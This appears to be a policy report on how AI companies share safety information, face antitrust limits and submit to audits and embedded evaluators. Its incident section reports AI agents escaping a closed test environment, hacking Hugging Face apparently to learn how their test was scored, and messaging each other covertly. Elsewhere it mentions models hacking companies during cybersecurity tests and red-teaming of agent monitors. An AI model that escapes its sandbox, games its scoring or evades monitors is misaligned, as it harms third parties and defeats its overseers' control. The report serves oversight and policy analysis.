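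- *Capabilities of concern.* These are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping someone develop a biological weapon, mounting cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

The first two categories are easier to share than the third. A jailbreak may work on several companies' models, and the recipient can test it within minutes without having to trust the sender. Sharing one also reveals little about the sender's plans. But a warning about a new capability reveals to competitors how far the sender has got, which makes close rivals compete harder in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model.

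The Forum reports that its members have successfully shared information, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this has supported their efforts to make their models safer. This is the Forum's assessment of its own scheme, and to test it an outsider would need to know how many of the shared flaws were new to the recipients, how many they fixed and how quickly. Publishing these figures would not help attackers, unlike publishing the flaws themselves.

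OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using the Forum in April 2026 to share ways of detecting distillation by Chinese developers, according to *Frontier Model Forum: AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real*, a business-advice article that relays reporting by Bloomberg. Distillation means training a model on large numbers of answers from another developer's model. All three companies lose if someone copies their models cheaply, so each has a commercial reason to help the others.

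That makes it an odd example of a safety spillover. The cooperation protects three American companies from competitors in China, and whether it makes anyone safer depends on how it affects the race. In Gan's model of two countries, a follower that copies less takes longer to catch up, which gives the leader more time to pause. But a leader that feels secure might use the time to move further ahead. The arrangement also gives Chinese developers no new reason to trust the companies involved.

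The agreement's membership and its reliance on voluntary sharing limit what it can do. All six companies are American, and xAI, which develops the Grok models, is not among them. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) called in an issue brief for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage companies to share information responsibly, which suggests that the agreement has not removed every obstacle. The brief recommends drawing on the cybersecurity industry, where the exchange of warnings is more mature. It also describes how developers can informally brief governments about a new capability or early results from internal tests.

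### A shared norm on written reasoning

Companies can also share a rule about how to build their models. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or another AI system can read it for signs of bad intentions. In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, including Korbak and Balesni, published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They argued that this form of monitoring was fragile, because some ways of improving models could also make their reasoning less informative. They recommended that developers measure how well an overseer can monitor the reasoning, publish the results and consider them when deciding how to train and release a model.

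The recommendation is a small test of whether rivals will follow a norm without a contract. To follow it, a developer might have to give up a cheaper or more capable design to keep its model's reasoning readable. The researchers signed as individuals, so their employers had not promised anything.

In December 2025 OpenAI published a set of tests for monitorability, and researchers at Google DeepMind also proposed a way to measure it. But monitorability is harder to preserve than to measure, and in September 2026 OpenAI reported that it had decreased.

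OpenAI's report can be read as a success or a failure of the norm. By publishing bad news about its own models, OpenAI did part of what the researchers asked and showed its competitors that they should check theirs. But the measurements were meant to influence decisions about training, and OpenAI's decisions did not prevent the decline. If keeping reasoning readable reduces performance, the other developers now have less reason to accept that loss alone. In Askell and colleagues' terms, one visible departure from the norm lowers trust that others will follow it.

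Rivals would also struggle to check one another. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in 2024, it showed customers only a summary of the model's reasoning, citing competitive advantage as one of its reasons. A competitor can use the full text to train its own model to solve problems the same way, a practice known as distillation. Hiding the text protects against this, but it also prevents rivals from seeing whether the company has kept its model's reasoning monitorable. An outside assessor with access to the full text could check this without sharing the text with rivals.

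### The incident disclosures of 2026

A run of disclosures in 2026 gave companies a chance to learn from each other's accidents. The first came from a victim. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, disclosed that someone had broken into its systems. It didn't yet know who was responsible. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, give the dates that followed:

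- *21 July.* OpenAI announced that its own AI agents had caused the intrusion during a test, for which it had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards.
- *27 July.* Hugging Face published a technical timeline of the attack.
- *30 July.* Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

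Meta made a disclosure in August and Google in September. In the same month, Reuters reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident.

Any competitor could learn from OpenAI's announcement. About 1,200 agents had escaped from the closed environment in which OpenAI was testing their hacking skills, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. A rival that ran similar tests could check whether its own environments were really closed and search its records for earlier escapes, without having to trust OpenAI.

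Anthropic may have done that. The breaches it disclosed dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency, but did not become public until nine days after OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI's disclosure may have prompted Anthropic to look, or Anthropic may already have been investigating and found it easier to publish while a competitor was taking most of the criticism. The timing fits both explanations. It is even weaker evidence of a spillover to Meta and Google, which came later and had many other reasons to review their tests. To show a spillover, a company would have to reveal when its review began and what prompted it.

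Even the second explanation would involve a kind of spillover. The first company to admit an accident suffers more damage to its reputation than those that follow. OpenAI's admission could therefore have made other companies more willing to disclose their own accidents, even if they learned nothing from it about testing. More disclosure would help the public and the victims, but a rival's systems become safer only if the rival also changes how it works.

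The incident did give one competitor a public argument for caution. In an essay on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down until safety work could catch up. Holland & Knight note that he cited the Hugging Face attack as a sign that existing safeguards were insufficient. He also argued from the growing use of AI to build more capable AI. OpenAI paused some of its own training after the attack.

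The attack also exposed a gap in the kind of testing that OpenAI and Anthropic had tried a year earlier. Around 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. A competitor that tested only OpenAI's released models would not have examined the system that did most of the damage.

There is no common procedure for these reports, so each company decides when and how much to publish. On 21 July, the day of OpenAI's announcement, Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill that would create a voluntary system for reporting AI safety incidents. A week earlier, the White House had announced "Gold Eagle", a clearinghouse for cybersecurity problems that AI discovers. Systems like these could warn every developer at once, including those outside the Frontier Model Forum.

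### What competitors may lawfully share

Competitors that cooperate too closely can break the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against collusion, forbids agreements that restrain trade. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts condemn some agreements, such as price fixing, without asking whether they did any good. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

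Safety fits that test awkwardly, because more competition does not necessarily make products safer. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered an engineering association's rule that barred members from bidding against each other on price. The association argued that low bids led to dangerous structures. The Court rejected this argument because it amounted to a claim that competition itself was harmful. AI companies that agreed to slow down would be making a similar claim.

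Sharing technical warnings carries the least antitrust risk. In a 2014 joint statement, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce antitrust law, said that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* argues that AI companies can treat model flaws, incident reports and defensive techniques in much the same way. Discussing a model's capabilities, its release date or how much to invest in training is riskier, because competitors could use those discussions to limit what they offer customers.

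A joint pause is the hardest case. Felstead thinks it could be the most useful safety measure available, but a court could easily see it as an agreement to restrict output, which is one of the main things the Sherman Act is meant to prevent. A company that slows down by itself avoids this problem because it has made no agreement. The same distinction applies to OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and help it instead. OpenAI could decide to stop competing on its own, but it would need the other project's consent to help, and that could turn the promise into an agreement.

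Slowing down alone is the legally safest form of restraint, but in Gan's model it achieves much less than a common rule would. The law also complicates verification. Pacing is easier to sustain when rivals can see each other's unreleased progress, but antitrust officials watch for exchanges of information about unreleased products. An embedded evaluator might reduce this conflict by confirming that a company is keeping to a limit without revealing its plans.

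Companies may hold back even where the law would probably allow them to cooperate. A business that loses a private antitrust case normally pays three times the damage it caused, so a slowdown that cost customers $1 billion could cost the companies $3 billion. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act limits the payment to the actual damage for qualifying joint research, and requires courts to apply the rule of reason. But it excludes agreements that restrict output, so it would not cover a pause. Felstead suspects that fear of regulators is also why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only released models in 2025.

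### The proposed exemption

On 23 July 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act to remove some of this uncertainty. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) presents the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage and distillation. The bill would also let companies work together to address cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, and the loss of control over advanced AI. Price fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts would remain illegal.

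*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Latta, 2026), a related House proposal from June, would go further by letting companies coordinate delays in training, testing or releasing AI to reduce defined security risks. Companies would first have to notify the Attorney General and the FTC in writing, describing the risk and the limits they planned to adopt, but they would not have to wait for approval. Banks's office does not mention joint delays in its list of what the Senate bill would allow.

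| Form of cooperation | Under existing law | Under Latta's amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing technical details of attacks and flaws | Usually acceptable | Protected if done for security |
| Testing each other's models | Depends on the details | Protected if done for security |
| Delaying a release or training run together | Could be an illegal limit on output | Protected after written notice |
| Exchanging prices or costs | Risks illegal collusion | Not protected as information sharing |

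To rely on the protection in Latta's amendment in court, a company would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and almost entirely for security reasons. Recipients of shared information would need internal controls to stop their staff from using it for other purposes. The Attorney General or the FTC could still ask a court to stop any cooperation that they considered dishonest or unreasonably anticompetitive.

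The amendment would also keep the written notices secret from the public. That would protect sensitive details, such as how a model could help someone build a weapon. But a developer outside the agreement, or in another country, could not read what the participants had promised. At most, it would see that several companies had slowed down. For restraint to influence developers outside the group, the participants would have to publish something about it themselves.

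The exemption's progress has been hard to follow. The bill tracker wtfvote.us, in *A bill to establish the applicability of antitrust laws* (2026), lists the separate Senate bill as being with the Judiciary Committee. Its sponsors have also tried to add the exemption to the annual defence bill. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in that legislation earlier in the year. Asianet Newsable relayed a Bloomberg report in which a person familiar with the matter said the proposal had become part of the bill.

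MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reported in November that the House had passed its version of the defence bill, but the Senate had not begun debating its own after a vote to start failed by 50 to 46 in July. On 1 December lawmakers were still discussing what to add to the final text, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), so the exemption was not yet law. If Congress does not pass it before the new members take their seats in January 2027, its supporters will have to start again.

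### Whether companies need a waiver

The companies have taken different positions on an antitrust waiver. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said in September 2026 that OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and needed no waiver to do so. But Amodei has called for a narrow one, and a Google executive endorsed the Banks–Schiff bill. Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together.

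These positions are compatible if they concern different kinds of cooperation. Asianet Newsable's account suggests that the three companies were discussing safety measures, not a general slowdown. The law may already permit such talks, as OpenAI says, but not clearly permit a joint pause, as the companies that want an exemption say.

Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, who runs the division now, invited AI companies to bring him their concerns. His department could review a specific plan in advance and say whether it intended to object. That would give companies some reassurance, but customers, competitors and state governments could still sue.

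Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has been more hostile to an exemption. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said, meaning that established companies would use safety rules to keep out competitors. Some lawmakers and smaller technology companies have the same worry, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Ferguson does not seem to oppose all guidance, though. In December 2024, he voted against the FTC's decision to withdraw its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors.

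A safety standard can exclude newcomers even if the companies that write it mean well. Suppose the leading companies agree that every advanced model must pass tests costing $50 million. The tests would take 0.1% of annual revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue, and half for a company with $100 million. The large companies would also know the tests better, because they would have designed them around their own models. If they shared safety information only with companies that met the standard, the newcomers that most needed help would not get it.

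Economic models differ on whether extra competitors add to the risk, so excluding newcomers would not necessarily make AI more dangerous. A rule that kept some out might reduce the danger while raising prices. The objection is strongest against standards that cost a lot and do little for safety, and the companies that write a standard are poorly placed to judge whether theirs is one of them. Sharing a jailbreak with everyone who might be vulnerable to it does not raise this problem, and neither does publishing the causes of an accident, which newcomers can read for free.

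## Audits and outside evaluators in AI companies

Competitors can't test a developer's internal safeguards the way they can test a jailbreak or a published safety method. When a developer says that it monitors its AI agents closely, competitors have to rely on its word. An audit, in which someone from outside the company examines its claims or practices, can provide evidence to support such a claim. Competitors may not see that evidence, though, because auditors usually work under an agreement with the company they examine.

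### From the claim to the reader

An audit needs a claim specific enough to be proved false, such as "our monitors catch AI agents that try to get around their restrictions." "Our models are safe" is too vague. The auditor also needs access to anything that might disprove the claim, in this case the monitors and the records of what they flagged. The auditor can attack the monitors to see what gets through, or read the records to see whether staff followed up on the alerts. The findings cover only the parts the auditor examined, and different people usually receive different versions of the report.

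In March 2026, a staff member of Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit that tests AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). The exercise uncovered several previously unknown vulnerabilities. A rival could conclude that the monitoring was flawed and that Anthropic had let an outsider look for the flaws, but it could learn little about the systems METR did not attack.

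*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "abstraction error" for cases where an auditor is right about what it examined but wrong about the company. The company may run a riskier model internally than the one the auditor saw. It may change a filter or add a tool a week after the audit. Safe components may be dangerous in combination, or a company may defend its public product well while leaving its stored models open to theft. A rival worried about secret progress should care most about the riskier internal model.

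Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while everyone else gets a summary or a redacted version. A competitor would see only the summary or redacted version, so how much a clean report reassures it depends on what it thinks of the auditor and how much it can tell about the audit's scope.

A hypothetical example shows how doubts about an auditor and about its access weaken an audit. Suppose a rival thinks a developer is equally likely to be keeping or breaking a promise. A good auditor finds 80% of breaches in the systems it examines and never raises a false alarm. If the rival fully trusts the auditor and believes it examined every relevant system, a clean report raises the rival's confidence in the developer from 50% to 83%. If the rival thinks there is a 50% chance that the auditor would approve anything,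 the same report raises its confidence only to 62.5%. The result is the same if the rival trusts the auditor but thinks half of any breaches would be in systems the auditor never saw. With both doubts, confidence rises only to about 56%.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how much confidence an audit can justify. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

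| Level | Typical length | Access | What the auditor could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, and a few internal documents | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2 | Months | Deeper access to key systems, safety documents and staff | Undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
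| 3 | Several years | Full access to models, staff and decisions | Collusion, tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. At level 2, they draw their own conclusions from direct evidence but still assume nobody is actively deceiving them. A customer might accept that assumption, but a suspicious competitor has no reason to. Brundage and colleagues concede that even level 3 would not satisfy a party that expected the company to cheat at every chance, at least when the stakes were very high. They describe level 4 as "treaty-grade" and suggest checking cooperation between the United States and China might require it.

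In January 2026, they considered level 1 the best of current practice and recommended level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought level 3 might be possible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, if large investments began soon. Money is probably not the main obstacle for the companies, because $5 million a year is 0.01% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion. Letting outsiders see everything is harder for companies to accept, and level 4 also depends on technology that nobody has finished building.

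### Tests before release

Most outside examinations have been much shallower. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let independent evaluators test early versions of its models before release. For GPT-5, it arranged outside tests of abilities such as working alone for long periods, deceiving overseers and carrying out cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes voluntary agreements with two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute.

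A government institute doesn't depend on the company it evaluates for income, which should make its findings more believable to other companies. But it usually tests the model from outside. Charnock and colleagues note that most evaluators send questions to a model through an interface and never see the developer's own working environment. Brundage and colleagues found that a few government institutes had received more, such as the model's written reasoning or internal documents, but that deeper access remained rare. Most assessments also covered a system at a single point in time, and companies often updated their systems without inviting the evaluators back. Industry insiders also doubt that CAISI has enough money and technical expertise to examine the newest models properly, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

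Even a well-equipped tester can't be sure that a result will hold outside the test. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how humans might lose control of AI systems, said it was very difficult to learn much beyond the specific settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said the problem grows as evaluators move from single models to groups of agents working together.

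Outside testing can also be dangerous. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two external partners had found incidents in which its models went beyond the intended boundaries of a cybersecurity test. A company that shares a model with lowered safeguards therefore needs to trust the tester's security as well as its honesty.

### Six days at OpenAI

Outside evaluators had more access to a company in the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood first spent two days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI then invited them back twice, for six days in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). That is at most 18 person-days of work on an incident that involved about 1,200 agents.

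METR reported in August that the agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. They seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. The messages give any developer that runs many agents at once a reason to check whether supposedly separate agents have found a way to communicate.

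Charnock and colleagues note that the investigators could not question the model involved or look directly at the infrastructure data. The investigators had so much material that they gave a large part of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated well below that of human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Because the investigators published these limits, readers could discount the findings accordingly. But the investigation covered a single incident, so a rival still could not tell whether OpenAI's other tests had the same weaknesses.

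### Evaluators inside the companies

Charnock and colleagues argue that companies should replace evaluators' short visits with standing arrangements. An embedded evaluator would have the same access as an employee doing similar work, and the developer would have to explain any refusal. They recommend that evaluators work continuously and publish detailed reports at least once a quarter. The developer could remove sensitive details from a report, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. Serious concerns that the developer failed to resolve would go to its board.

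In his essay of 12 September, Amodei also promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded by promising the same. This is a clearer spillover than the spread of safety frameworks after 2023, because Altman was openly answering Amodei. The arrangements the two companies then set up differed a good deal.

Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture as an outside evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, to lead the work. By mid-October it had also given access to METR. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says the six researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It can't block what METR publishes, but it can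 ask METR to remove information in a few narrow categories, including customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may then tell the public what kind of information it removed and whether it agreed with the removal.

METR is the only evaluator with this degree of access. Anthropic has two lower tiers, and organisations in the lowest, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, need the company's permission to publish. Six people may also be too few. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with Anthropic's internal documents. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners that regulators station in large banks, but Krell pointed out that bank examiners work in whole teams and follow procedures established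 over decades.

OpenAI announced its arrangements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. It chose four organisations and agreed different terms with each.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | Time | Subject | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone would notice | Can't freely publish what employees say |
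| METR | Not specified | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | Covers only that run; a second, broader study awaits agreement |
| Transluce | Six weeks | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Not specified | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

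Under Apollo Research's terms, OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo's assessors may speak to. If anyone else approaches the assessors, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. They can publish what an employee tells them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions it worked under and the limits they imposed. Apollo can also say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

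Critics argue that this falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said employees help assessors find their blind spots. The most serious gap for a rival, which thezvi identifies in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

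OpenAI replied that there are no agreed standards yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. It has said it intends to give Transluce broader access for about eight weeks in early 2027. If Apollo began work when it announced the project, its four months will end in March 2027, so rivals know the terms of the assessment well before they can see its findings.

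Employees may also be reluctant to help evaluators. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, had helped write the 2025 paper on readable reasoning. They told CNBC they believed OpenAI had dismissed them over how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*). Whichever account is right, employees who saw the dismissals will probably be more hesitant to volunteer information to assessors.

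### The White House Accord

Four other companies have joined OpenAI and Anthropic in a weaker promise. On 29 September, executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, SpaceXAI (also known as xAI), OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

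Officials and the companies met on 3 December to set dates. The White House statement, which Reuters reported, covers four layers of control:

- *Internal controls.* By 31 December 2026, the companies are to announce how they will monitor their models' alignment and keep them out of systems they should not enter. Minimum internal standards should be in place by 31 January 2027.
- *An internal team.* Each company is to form a team to monitor model safety by 31 December.
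- *An external auditor.* Each company is to hire one by the same date.
- *The board.* An independent committee of each company's board "will aim" to meet by 31 January to review compliance.

The Accord is voluntary, and a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty under it. A company could meet the December deadline by hiring a firm for a level 1 audit of one product and publishing nothing. CNBC reported in October that nobody had settled how to fund the evaluators, what access they would get or who they would report to, and the December deadlines do not settle those questions.

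The Accord may still spread a practice to companies that would not have adopted it on their own, particularly Meta and Nvidia. Its effect on the race is more doubtful because, as Gan argues, auditing safety work does not change how much each lab gains from moving fast.

### A standards body run by the companies

Common standards would let a rival compare one company's audit with another's. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to write such standards through a new organisation, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who in July 2026 proposed a body, funded mostly by industry, that would test the most powerful systems before release.

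Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The new body would set standards for testing AI models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). FINRA answers to a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. The three AI companies also wanted federal oversight at first, but the draft executive order that would have provided it did not win enough support within the Trump administration. Nobody has said how the new body would enforce its standards.

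Its planners have not agreed on its scope either. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of the plan by 李, reports that some of them want the body to run its own tests because CAISI may be unable to keep up, though this could duplicate CAISI's work. They expect to leave Meta and many developers of open models out of the first round of assessments, although the standards could cover these developers later if their models became capable enough. That would leave a large gap in what rivals could learn about one another. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has rejected joint standards and thinks each company should take responsibility for its own products.

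Smaller competitors have the opposite worry, that the standards will apply to them but they will have no say in them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who would write them.

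Reports differ in how firmly they describe the Authority's existence. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on such a body with Anthropic and Google. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* gave a hoped-for launch date of the end of 2026 or early 2027. No launch had been confirmed by early December, so the Authority is best treated as a plan.

### Audits required by law

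A law can impose audits on companies that would never volunteer for them. Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with the law. Each developer writes its own framework, so two companies could both pass their audits while following quite different standards.

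Two recently signed California laws deal with AI auditors, according to Random Lengths News. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity. On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations that would go much further. The state would set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It could also limit the use of AI to build more capable AI, and order a company to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. The recommendations would need further action to take effect.

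Three federal bills would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. Its discussion draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies, whereas the other two bills rely on independent verification organisations. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which is a long time at the current pace of AI development.

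Compulsory audits make cooperation easier because a company that opens itself to inspection knows that its competitors must do the same. Under the Accord, it can't be sure that they will. If the state decides who qualifies as an auditor, the company also doesn't have to trust one that a competitor picked for itself. But these laws can't force Chinese laboratories to admit inspectors, and international promises have not filled the gap. In the Paris call for AI safety and security, six governments and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, agreed to some independent testing. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that neither the American nor the Chinese government has signed, and that it is unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

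### Independence and confidentiality

The Gujarat experiment gives good reason to care who chooses and pays an auditor. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. Anthropic acknowledges that standards for funding are unsettled and has discussed pilots with non-profits that would fund their own work. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic's criteria exclude evaluators that own its shares or take its funding. Accenture would not meet those criteria, so a rival should probably give more weight to METR's findings.

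An evaluator that refuses a company's money still needs the company's permission to come back, so it isn't fully independent. Charnock and colleagues would fix access rights in advance. That helps for as long as the contract lasts, but only a law can stop a company from declining to renew it. Brundage and colleagues want someone other than the audited company to pay for audits at level 3 and above, but the Frontier Model Forum notes that few organisations can do rigorous assessments even now. If those few rely on donations, they will struggle to keep pace with the companies they examine.

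The field is small, so the same people and organizations deal with each other in several roles. Apollo has done joint research with OpenAI. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, is listed as a possible scientific adviser to the Standards Authority, which would certify auditors such as METR. None of this shows that anyone has softened a finding, and evaluators who know a company's systems well are likely to find more problems. The usual safeguards are public disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before staff move between auditors and companies, and several auditors working separately. Brundage and colleagues would add an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit that could withdraw accreditation under government-approved standards.

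Secrecy is harder to deal with because companies often have good reasons for it. A full account of a security weakness would help attackers, and embedded evaluators may come across trade secrets. Companies can limit that risk by supervising evaluators on site and controlling what they take away. But a company may also want to hide information that is merely embarrassing or legally damaging. California is suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and what the state's attorney general describes as dozens of other incidents showing a loss of control. A company facing such a lawsuit has a reason to prefer that nobody keep written records. Charnock and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance how to handle publication and demands from courts.

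Outside evaluators can at least tell readers which evidence they have to take on trust. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses part of an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, METR tries to mark each place where its conclusions rest on non-public evidence, including Anthropic's internal tests and a survey of how its staff use its models. METR did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave out the details of this evidence.

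Greater openness also has a drawback for pacing. Boise State Public Radio mentions a recent report on how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up model development. The report raised concern about how close the leading companies are to fully automating that work. A competitor might read such a report as a reason for caution or as a sign that it is falling behind.

Charnock and colleagues suggest that embedded evaluators could eventually check pacing commitments, which might reassure rivals without revealing how advanced a company is. METR is a natural candidate because Anthropic and OpenAI have both already trusted it with sensitive access. But its first assessment at OpenAI covers a single training run, so METR could not tell Anthropic whether OpenAI had another under way.

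## Pledges to slow down and whether they were kept

A company that can't inspect a rival can still compare what the rival promised with what it later said it had done. Researchers have done this for the promises AI companies made to the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

### Scoring the promises of 2023 and 2024

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies that signed eight voluntary commitments. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. Two researchers scored each company on each question, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024, and gave a point if this evidence was enough to show that the company had kept that part of its promise. Their first scores agreed in 76% of cases,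 and the whole team settled the rest. Many disagreements arose because the commitments were vaguely worded.

OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored 13%. The average was about 53%. The results for individual promises are more informative than these overall scores.

| Promise | Companies with public evidence of keeping it (out of 16) |
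|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Belong to a forum that shares information about risks | 7 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Test models for every type of risk named in the pledge | 2 |
| Run a programme for detecting insider threats | 1 |

Every company described its models' abilities, which it had a commercial reason to do anyway. Every company also joined a forum, but fewer than half belonged to one that demonstrably shared information about risks. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. They averaged 17% on that commitment, and 11 scored zero.

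A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company may have kept a promise without saying so. This is most likely for security, because describing defences in detail can help attackers. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. The scoring could also be generous, since a company received credit for a constructive step even if it did something else that undermined the promise. The scores can't show what the companies would have done without the promises.

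The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74% against about 40% for the others. Membership may spread good practice, but four of the six founded the Forum in the same month they signed the commitments, so they were probably already the companies most inclined to do this work.

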